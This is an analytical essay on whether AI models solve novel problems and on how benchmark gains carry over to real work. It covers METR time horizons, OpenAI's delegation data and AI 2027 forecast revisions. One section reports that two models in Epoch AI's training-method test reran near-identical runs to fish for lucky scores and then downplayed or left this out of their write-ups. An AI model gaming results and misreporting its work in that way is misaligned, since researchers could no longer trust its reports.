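These results are strong evidence against the idea that models can only return answers they have seen. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is especially strong evidence because many papers had assumed the hypothesis was true, and a system that merely continued the usual text about it would have assumed the same.

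But both questions were already familiar. Mathematicians had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, and the training data surely contained its exact statement, many equivalent versions and accounts of failed attempts. Nobody had to notice that there was a problem, decide what would count as a solution or judge whether the question was worth asking. Both questions were extraordinarily hard, but they were stated as neatly as the plain version of the baker's shop problem.

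### The recombination objection

A common objection is that such results only combine known pieces. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender (2026) make a related criticism in *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype*, an article in MIT Technology Review. They argue that the mathematical results announced that summer turned out to be less novel than they looked once experts examined them. The article appeared in September, before either of the two results above, so it does not address them.

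The search for unusual elliptic curves is a clearer example. An elliptic curve is a kind of equation, and its rank measures how plentiful its rational solutions are. Nobody yet knows whether ranks have an upper limit. Quanta Magazine reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted searches had raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32 in about three months. The central idea behind the searches was not new, since they used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies had pioneered in 2006.

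The usual reply is that people also make discoveries by recombining what is already known. Kenneth Ribet had shown that proving part of an older conjecture would be enough to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and Andrew Wiles proved that part in the 1990s. Few would call his proof mere recombination, because finding a combination that worked was the hard part. In his account of o3, Chollet also treats recombination as the way a model handles novelty, rather than as a sign that it can't.

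The reply answers the general objection but is weaker against the narrower complaint about elliptic curves, where the searchers already knew which technique to use. Choosing among thousands of techniques, with no hint about which of them fit together, is a different achievement from taking a known technique further. An expert has to read the proof and trace where its ideas came from to tell which of the two a model has done, because a computer check establishes only that the proof is correct.

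### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had to decide what to invent, rather than prove a fixed statement. The task was to find a new post-training method that beat a strong existing one. For comparison, Epoch AI used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a human invention in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The SDPO paper was too recent for either model to have seen it in training. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

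Neither method came close to matching SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it also made training much slower, and only 15% counted after correcting for the slowdown. Even this seems to have come from copying methods that Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated almost identical training runs until one scored well by chance, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A researcher who delegated this work would have had to check all of it, which removes much of the benefit of delegating.

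The SDPO paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 also tried to build it but stopped after several experiments went badly. Neither model matched the original, and Fable 5 didn't either when Epoch AI gave it the paper.

If a model can't match SDPO even when given the instructions, its low score without them could reflect a lack of good ideas, a failure to carry them out, or both. The standard is also demanding, because researchers publish the methods that work, and nobody knows how many capable people would have found something as good in the same 3,000 hours. One invention is a small sample, although Radar Digital's *FrontierML* reports that five models all fell below the target on a set of 25 machine-learning research challenges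 in November.

Models have done better when an experiment takes less time. One contest is to train a small image classifier as fast as possible. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on LessWrong, reports that Fable introduced a new idea. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly made small adjustments, such as shortening the training schedule from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75. Runs are short enough that the testers repeated each solution 200 times. Epoch AI's task also produced a score, but every attempt used a noticeable part of the budget. This fits Karpathy's claim that a checkable result helps most when a model can try again quickly.

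### Research without a score

Much research has no agreed score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data in tables no longer resemble a model's training data. The original researchers then graded the agents' papers as they would submissions to a leading conference. The agents could not remember or look up the original findings because they were not public.

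Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for the model and further money for experiments. The agents did all of the engineering, reviewed the literature, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments. They also started with ideas similar to the original researchers'. But the agents' papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents began to struggle when their first ideas ran into difficulty. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious hypotheses after small, weak experiments, then wrote papers about negative results and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

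In fifteen rounds of review, a separate copy of the model never recommended accepting the agents' drafts. It raised many of the same faults as the human experts, such as examples that an agent had picked by hand. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims but didn't reconsider the data or the method. This resembles the cases in which a model can say that the car has to be at the car wash but still recommends walking. However, both papers were bad, so the study can't show whether the AI reviewer would have recognised a good one.

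Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and might have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, and saw nearly all of the same failures. They have not yet published results for the models of late 2026. Given how results on ARC-AGI-3 changed between March and September, their findings describe that summer's agents better than the current ones.

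### A new answer, a new method and a new framing

It is useful to distinguish problems with new answers, new methods and new framings, because a model can succeed at one kind and fail at another. People on both sides of this debate tend to group them all together as "novel problems".

A new answer is a result that nobody had before. It can come from an old technique, as an elliptic curve of rank at least 32 did. Models now regularly produce new answers in mathematics, sometimes without guidance.

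A new method, meaning a way of solving problems that was not in the training data, is harder to establish because someone has to compare it with everything already known. The algorithm for 3-SAT is the strongest case so far. To refute the hypothesis, Claude had to supply a faster procedure than any that existed, so its answer was itself a new method, even if parts of it were familiar. Epoch AI's test is evidence against models finding new methods in machine learning, at least for the models of mid-2026.

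ARC-AGI-3 is the best evidence that leading models can now handle problems framed in ways they have not seen before, since Astra had to discover the rules and the goal of each game. The Riemann hypothesis was difficult, but it is not evidence either way because its framing was as familiar as any in mathematics.

Working within someone else's framing of a problem is also easier than finding a better one. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 made sure every game could be won, so a player who got stuck knew there was more to discover. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had no such guarantee. When an experiment failed, they had to judge whether the idea was wrong, the test was too weak or the question needed reframing, and they usually decided the idea was wrong.

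## Do gains on benchmarks carry over to work without quick, clear feedback?

People in many jobs get no score for their work, like the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. Somebody has to work out what needs doing, and the first sign of a mistake may come weeks later. Benchmarks have a stated task and a scored answer, so anyone who uses them to forecast progress in other work has to know how much worse AI does at that work than on benchmarks, and whether it is improving as fast.

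### Messy tasks in METR's first study

Kwa and colleagues examined both questions in the 2025 paper that introduced METR's time horizon. They scored the longer tasks in their suite for messiness, giving a task one point for each of 16 properties that make real work awkward. For example, a task got a point if the instructions didn't explain how METR would score the result, if the surroundings changed while the model worked, or if the model could make a mistake it couldn't undo.

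Models did worse on messy tasks than on clean ones of similar length, by roughly 8% for each extra point of messiness. But success rates rose at a similar speed in the messier and cleaner halves of the tasks.

The first finding is about the level of ability and the second is about how fast it grows. If ability grows at the same rate on clean and messy work, messy work trails by a fixed lag, which a forecaster can add. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months on clean work but every seven months on messy work, the ratio between the two horizons doubles about every seven and a half months, and adding a fixed delay will not correct the forecast.

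The messiness study is weaker support for a fixed lag than it first appears. The tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16 for messiness, and none scored above 8. The researchers estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. They compared tidy programming tasks with somewhat less tidy ones, and most office work falls outside that range.

The slope also depends on which tasks are in the suite. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, partly because GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and the horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and so a slightly different trend. If changing some of the software tasks can shorten the estimated doubling time by a fifth, there is little reason to expect exactly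 the same rate in management or scientific research.

Naam thinks benchmark designers tend to choose clean tasks because they need results that a program can mark as right or wrong. To answer that criticism, METR needed tasks that no program could score.

### Designing evaluations and judging arguments

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included some tasks without quick, clear feedback. According to Newsroom America, which summarised a report in MIT Technology Review, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to rate. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments.

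Designing an evaluation is a good example of work with slow feedback. A program can check that an evaluation runs, but not whether it measures anything important. The evaluation's designers may not discover for months that models can cheat on it. The researchers' ratings are used in place of that later evidence.

Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These statements conflict if the bar is usefulness, but both could be true if a design can pass the bar without being useful to METR, for instance because it is competent but adds nothing to METR's existing tests. Either way, the models improved over the year but still could not be relied on to design evaluations.

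The ratings don't measure improvement in units comparable with a time horizon, so nobody knows whether going from "clearly below" to "borderline above" equals one doubling or five. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Without an established trend, neither forecasters nor their critics can show whether judgment is improving as fast as programming or more slowly.

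Models did worse than people on the philosophical arguments. METR's September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 had also included a test of conceptual reasoning, which METR (2026) describes as a dataset of rated arguments. Philosophy has no answer key, so such a test has to be scored against people's judgments. A model that disagrees with the raters loses marks even if it has noticed something they missed. The result is therefore stronger evidence that models don't yet match expert opinion than that they reason badly.

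METR saw a similar weakness when it tested Claude Mythos 5 in June. On an open-ended research task, METR observed the model "making poor choices around which metrics of success to focus on" and which information to prioritise. A program can score performance on a metric only after someone has chosen the metric. The model also occasionally misread nuanced instructions in difficult software tasks.

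METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in September and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. METR based this mainly on the model's performance in a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly, and on information from Anthropic. It still thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, though METR was uncertain about this.

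### The tasks that OpenAI's researchers hand over

Records of ordinary work avoid one weakness of these tests, since nobody designed the tasks to be scored. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often the company's agents finished research tasks from staff without needing further help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

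METR's curve makes it possible to compare this rise with the benchmark trend. Going from 23% to 46% multiplies the odds of success by about 2.8. With the steepness used earlier (b = 0.6), the curve predicts the following:

| Doubling time of the horizon | Predicted success in October, starting from 23% in March |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 35% |
| 3.6 months | 49% |
| OpenAI's estimate | 46% |

On tasks of this length, OpenAI's agents improved almost as fast as the recent benchmark trend. This is the best evidence so far that progress on benchmarks carries over to real work at a similar rate.

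The comparison assumes that staff delegated similar tasks in both months. As the agents improved, staff may have given them harder two-to-four-hour tasks, which would hide some of the progress. Or staff may have learned which tasks to delegate and how to describe them, so that some of the improvement came from staff rather than the agents. It is also uncertain how steeply success falls with task length in OpenAI's work. If it falls more gently there, the same rise in success implies a faster doubling time.

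Models perform much worse on these tasks than on benchmarks. A success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours implies a 50% horizon of somewhat under three hours, whereas recent models could finish benchmark tasks that take about a working week. Newsroom America notes that OpenAI reported worse results on its employees' tasks than on the easier, more verifiable ones in METR's original suite.

Averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code that serves models to users. If the tasks were about equally long, a gap that large would correspond on METR's curve to a sixteenfold difference in horizon, or four doublings. The company's average could therefore rise or fall a good deal just because staff delegated more of one kind of work.

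The worse result for code is surprising because programming is the standard example of work that a program can check. One possible reason is that code for serving models has to stay fast and reliable under heavy use, and unit tests cover only part of that. A training run produces a steady stream of measurements for an agent to watch. If that is the reason, Karpathy's criterion still works, but only when applied to the particular task, because "programming" is too broad a category for a forecaster to predict how much feedback an agent will get.

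In September, OpenAI said in an earlier post, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had built an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. On METR's curve, agents with OpenAI's October results would finish, without help, about one in eight tasks that would take a person three working days. Such agents "can carry out" these tasks in the sense that they sometimes succeed, but most managers would not accept that success rate from an intern. The definition also leaves people to frame the problems, and people still set OpenAI's research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

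### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on a wider range of work, using 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay in fields such as design, animation, architecture and data analysis. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and people judge whether its work is at least as good as the freelancer's. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% at high effort. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

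This counts against the strongest version of the view that ability grows only where a program can check the answer. No program marks an animation as correct, and the agent doesn't learn during the project whether the client will accept it. If success had followed METR's curve with a doubling every 3.6 months, 2.5% would have become about 17%. The starting figure is imprecise because it represents only six of 240 projects, but starting from 5% would still give only about 30%, well below Fable's score.

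However, freelance projects of this kind are unusually well specified. The client has already decided what they want and written it down, and the index leaves out work that requires talking to the client along the way. Judges can also compare the agent's work with a finished professional version, which an ordinary client doesn't have. The projects are more like designing a baker's new shop sign than working out why fewer people come into the bakery on Tuesdays.

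The gap between Fable and the other two models also shows the risk of forecasting from a single model. A forecaster who looked only at GPT-6 Astra, which had nearly perfect results on ARC-AGI-3, would have estimated freelance automation at half its actual level.

### Are real-work horizons 33 times shorter?

The most direct attempt to measure the gap is Naam's comparison of benchmarks with real work at OpenAI and Google. The calculation runs roughly as follows:

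1. Take a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks.
2. Convert that score into a METR time horizon, here the length of task at which the model should succeed 80% of the time.
3. From the company's own data, estimate the length of task at which its agents succeed 80% of the time in real work.
4. Divide the benchmark horizon by the real-work horizon.

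For the best model from any company on September 1, 2026, the conversion gave a horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam puts this at 133 times OpenAI's real-work horizon and 177 times Google's, so the real-work horizons were about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. When Naam instead used each company's benchmark estimate for its own models, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. The original *AI 2027* scenario projected horizons 111 and 114 times as long as the real ones.

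The matched ratios of 33 and 41 are the relevant ones here, because the larger ratios mix differences between models with differences between kinds of work. The matched ratios don't depend on Anthropic's models, so they are also a partial answer to a critic's suggestion to Naam that Anthropic might simply be far ahead. They don't establish whether Anthropic has a similar gap. Anthropic has published less data of this kind, and it redacted from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

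Naam also discusses the objection about impossible tasks. A researcher might ask an agent to fix a fault that lies in someone else's system, or to implement an idea that could never work. METR removes broken tasks from its suite, but nobody filters a day's requests at OpenAI in this way.

Even a few such tasks can change the result a lot. Take OpenAI's 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and again assume b = 0.6 for the tasks that an agent could do. The measured 80% horizon then depends on how many tasks nobody could have done:

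| Impossible tasks | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 28 minutes |
| One in ten | 16 minutes |
| One in eight | 12 minutes |

One impossible task in eight would therefore be enough to produce Naam's figure for OpenAI. The 80% horizon on the possible tasks alone would be about 38 minutes, and the ratio would fall from 33 to about 10. The share of impossible tasks is unknown, but one in eight doesn't seem far-fetched for research.

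The human times may not be comparable either. METR times people who are new to a project. Kwa and colleagues found that on issues in METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. If OpenAI's task lengths reflect how long its own researchers would take, a task it lists at 38 minutes might take a newcomer over three hours. Even a fivefold difference would reduce a ratio of 10 to about 2.

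The choice of tasks, by contrast, probably raises the measured success rate and narrows the gap. People usually delegate tasks they expect an agent to manage, and they can break a large job into manageable pieces first. OpenAI's figures leave out any work that its researchers didn't think worth handing over.

The benchmark side of the ratio is also uncertain. In March, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours, which is wide because the model could do nearly all the tasks in METR's suite. Across that interval, a ratio of 33 could become anything from about 15 to 180. Converting an index score into hours adds further error.

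A horizon near 12 minutes may also be unreliable. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly changes for tasks that take a person between 2 and 30 minutes. If OpenAI's tasks follow the same pattern, a tiny difference in ability could move the horizon from 5 minutes to 25 and change the ratio fivefold. The 50% horizon is over two hours, outside that range, so it gives a more stable comparison. With b = 0.6 for the benchmark, OpenAI's gap at 50% success is about 14.

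Naam is very likely right that models do much worse on real research tasks than benchmark horizons suggest. The figure of 33 is less certain, because reasonable corrections could make it several times smaller and selection bias could make it larger again.

### Is the gap growing?

Like the errors in METR's human timings, most of these problems affect the level but not the slope, if they were about as large in June as in October. So the objections to the 33 don't address Naam's more important claim, that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicted.

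That claim has to be consistent with the rise from 23% to 46% between March and October, which was close to the trend. Most of the improvement may have come before June. Or agents may have become much better at two-hour tasks while still making careless mistakes on short ones, in which case the 50% horizon would rise faster than the 80% horizon. Staff may also have given the agents harder work as they improved. All three explanations are plausible, and OpenAI's figures aren't enough to choose between them.

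Suppose the real-work horizon at 80% success is now 12 minutes, the benchmark horizon is 33 times as long, and the benchmark horizon continues to double every 3.6 months. The future then depends mostly on how fast the real-work horizon doubles:

| Doubling time in real work | Gap after two years | Time until real-work horizon reaches 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 months | 7 times | 21 months |
| 3.6 months | 33 times | 28 months |
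| 7 months | About 310 times | 54 months |

In the middle row, the lag stays at about 18 months, so forecasters who extrapolate from benchmarks would predict gains too early but get the pace of change right.

If the gap between benchmark scores and performance at real work were shrinking, it would be easy to miss, because benchmarks might seem to slow down or run out of hard tasks while agents rapidly became useful in offices. The best sign of a shrinking gap so far is that scores on the Remote Labor Index rose faster than expected from METR's curve. Part of that rise could have come from developers fixing simple failures, such as unusable files, which can be fixed only once.

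If the gap is growing, new benchmark records become a little less informative each year. A model might complete fully specified, year-long programming projects but still need a person to check every few hours whether an ordinary research project is on a sensible course. The third view predicts this pattern where feedback is slow or ambiguous. METR's judgment tasks come closest to testing that prediction, but they aren't rated on a scale that could confirm or refute it.

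The evidence differs by type of work. For well-specified tasks without an automatic score, such as freelance projects, the gap seems to be fixed or shrinking. For the research tasks that OpenAI's staff delegate, a roughly fixed lag fits the results at around 50% success, but judging by Naam's figures, reliability may be falling further behind. Nobody has measured a rate for choosing what to work on.

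OpenAI could resolve much of the uncertainty about its own work by giving each new model the same sample of requests from its researchers. People would need to remove the impossible tasks and time both a newcomer and an insider on some of the rest. The company would then know whether its agents had improved or its staff had changed what they asked for.

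## How forecasters have defended and revised their predictions

Several forecasters have published predictions of when advanced AI will arrive, although nobody has a settled measure of AI's progress in ordinary work. Some have also publicly explained each change to their predictions, so we can check which evidence changed their minds.

The fullest record of forecasters defending and revising their predictions comes from the AI Futures Project. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarises the group's April 2025 scenario. In it, AI agents improve gradually through 2026, coding agents substantially speed up AI research in 2027, and AI reaches superintelligence by early 2028. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and forecaster Eli Lifland, who helped write the scenario, have since moved their dates later and then earlier again.

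### The year in the title

The forecasters considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI to arrive (the mode), but many readers thought they were confident it would arrive then. The median, the date by which a forecaster gives the event an even chance, can be much later. Suppose a forecaster gives 2026 a 10% chance, 2027 18%, 2028 14% and 2029 10%, and leaves 48% for later years. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the total first passes 50%. This forecaster gives an 82% chance that the event will not happen in 2027.

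AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the two men's medians for AGI, here meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
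| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland moved his forecast from 2060 to 2050 after badly underestimating progress on two benchmarks. Kokotajlo and Lifland are right that their medians were both later than 2027 by April 2025. But those medians then moved later by about two and a half years for Kokotajlo and three and a half for Lifland, and the difference between a mode and a median can't explain that.

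Other forecasters moved the same way. Wiblin (2026) describes how short forecasts spread through the field in early 2025, after the first reasoning models, and how opinion had swung back by the second half of the year. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, lengthened his forecast in August 2025, after the release of GPT-5. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Redwood Research, 2025), he reports that time horizons in software were on or somewhat above trend, but sees no particular reason to expect qualitatively faster progress over the next two years. An on-trend result can still lengthen a forecast, because anyone who had allowed for a sudden acceleration has to lower its probability when it fails to arrive.

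### Why the December 2025 model added years

The group's next model moved the date much further than any news about AI had. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) first extends METR's time horizon to the level needed for an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff. It then adjusts for slower growth in computing power and staff, and for AI's help with AI research. Later stages cover "research taste", the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results.

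The new model put full coding automation 3 to 5 years later than its predecessor. With Lifland's settings, one version of the old model had given January 2027, and the new one gave December 2031. The group broke down the five years roughly as follows:

| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less benefit from AI's help before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
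| Allowing for the computing power that experiments need | 1 year |
| Revised estimates, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |

Only about 0.6 of those years came from horizons growing more slowly than expected. Most of the rest came from fixing the model. The old model contained a bug, and it assumed that if AI permanently doubled research output, progress would stay twice as fast, although discoveries usually get harder as the easy ones run out. The group deserves credit for publishing all this, but it shows that a forecast can move five years with very little new information about AI. Kokotajlo's own forecast moved less, from about 2027 to 2029.

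The date also depends on whether each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the one before, as Kokotajlo prefers to assume. If every doubling took the same time and his other settings were unchanged, the Automated Coder would arrive five years later, in 2034, or in 2030 if each doubling took four months, as recent ones have.

His argument is that AI will eventually do better than people at tasks of every length, so the horizon has to become infinite at some point. In a discussion on its blog, the AI Futures Project pointed to a toy model of this. Let the quality of a person's work after *t* hours be h₀ + h*t*, and the quality of an AI's work be a₀ + a*t*. The AI starts ahead but improves its work more slowly, so the person catches up at:

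t = (a₀ − h₀) / (h − a)

The AI's horizon is the time the person takes to catch up with it. Suppose the AI starts 10 units ahead and the person gains 2 units an hour. The horizon is 10 hours if the AI gains 1 unit an hour, 20 hours if it gains 1.5, and 100 hours if it gains 1.9. If the AI gains 2, the person never catches up. Steady improvement in the AI therefore makes the horizon grow faster and faster.

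A reader trained in physics objected that neither line would stay straight, because extra time brings shrinking gains and eventually none. An AI also wouldn't need an infinite horizon to surpass people, since nobody's career is long enough for a 100-year task. Both arguments concern horizons far beyond what METR has measured, so the existing data can't settle the disagreement, which changes forecasts by several years.

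### Earlier dates in 2026

In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. He also wrote down what would bring his dates forward, including benchmark trends that kept their pace. They did, and AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved both men's medians for the Automated Coder by about a year and a half:

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
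|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The April revision relied mainly on METR's new task suite, which showed a faster trend, and on Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which continued that trend. Kokotajlo and Lifland had both estimated the current doubling time at 5.5 months, and they lowered their estimates to 4 and 4.5 months respectively.

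Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought full automation would require, from three years to one year at 80% success, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or about six months if each takes four months. Estimates of the required horizon were judgments, and they varied enormously. Lifland's estimate in the December model was about 125 years.

In August they gave this uncertainty as a reason to add other measures. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that it was unclear which horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would. They now also used the revenue of the leading AI company and, as their favourite measure, the *uplift* in coding, meaning how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means no benefit, so they assumed that uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals:

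doublings needed = log₂((uplift at full automation − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 now, 20 at full automation, and five months per doubling. These estimates give log₂(19/1), or about 4.2, doublings, which take 21 months and end in May 2028.

The present uplift is hard to measure. A METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff put it at 4 in a survey. Changing only this number in the formula gives:

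| Uplift in August 2026 | Doublings needed | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| 2 | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| 4 | 2.7 | September 2027 |

In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It cited the survey's small sample and framing, and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions.

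The three measures (horizon, uplift and revenue) gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the settings for all three, and they acknowledged that their existing views might have subconsciously influenced those choices. Their final ranges were still wide. Kokotajlo gave an 80% chance to dates between January 2027 and April 2030, and Lifland to dates between June 2027 and October 2070. They clarified that the dates assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, so a delay caused by a government-imposed slowdown would not show that the forecasts were wrong.

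### METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic

The largest revision followed METR's November 5, 2026 report on whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and headcount. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they thought the true figure could easily be nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

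The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When all developers' models were included, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the index might have understated Anthropic's earlier results, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

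METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI's help accounted for perhaps 80% of it. If so, AI's help alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast using the 1.9 figure (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), or about 1.3 times as fast using the 1.4 figure.

Readers can't check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR acknowledged that outsiders must therefore take more of its conclusions on trust than it would like. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, still considers the central finding significant, partly because METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

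The evidence from released models is less clear. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged rate. A lasting acceleration becomes visible only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks that doubling the rate of progress is a bigger feat than it sounds. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons roughly as follows:

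1. Progress comes from both more computing power and better algorithms. If each supplied half of past growth and computing power did not speed up, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total.
2. Better algorithms need researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the gain in algorithms. Cotra takes the gain as 2 to 3, so labour speeds up by 4 to 9.
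3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times the original amount.

Cotra calls the result very uncertain but notes that it fits informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their uplift at about 12. Those reports are modest support, given METR's own doubts about what staff surveys can show.

### A result with less than a 4% chance

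Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November had been under 4% even in their most aggressive model, which used Kokotajlo's settings.

Everyone in the group now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed progress substantially. Such an AI is roughly one that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

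If a model gives an event a 4% chance and the event happens, its users should trust the model less. Suppose a forecaster puts 70% on a model that gave the event 4%, and 30% on a rival that gave it 30%. By Bayes' rule, the first model's new share is:

(0.70 × 0.04) / (0.70 × 0.04 + 0.30 × 0.30) = 0.028 / 0.118 = 24%

This calculation treats the event as certain, but forecasters had only a report of it. Suppose METR would have published such a report with 80% probability if the speed-up was real and 20% if it was not. The report then had a probability of 22% under the first model and 38% under the rival, so the first model keeps 58% of the weight. How much forecasters should revise their predictions therefore depends heavily on how reliable the redacted evidence was.

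In one method, the group kept the old model and discarded every simulated future that didn't match the new speed-up. In the remaining simulations, the median date for a superhuman researcher was February 2027. This estimate relies on a few unusual runs of a model that had just predicted poorly. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, but several of them used data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Lifland and colleagues said they had published quickly because of the urgency and had reached no strong conclusion about why their model was wrong.

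The result also surprised Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. METR's lower figure, for all developers, would imply a speed-up close to the top of that range, which is much less surprising.

### How the scenario scored

The AI Futures Project had also been comparing its scenario with events. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario's rapid takeoff begins in January 2027, 21 months after the scenario was published. At 65% of the pace, reaching that point would take 32 months, which moves the takeoff to late 2027. By July, preliminary figures had raised the estimate to 75%, and in August the group gave a range of 70–90%.

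The average combines some large misses with some near hits. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the original model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph the authors had shared, which contained an error. Counting every prediction equally, instead of averaging by category, would have changed the February average to 75%.

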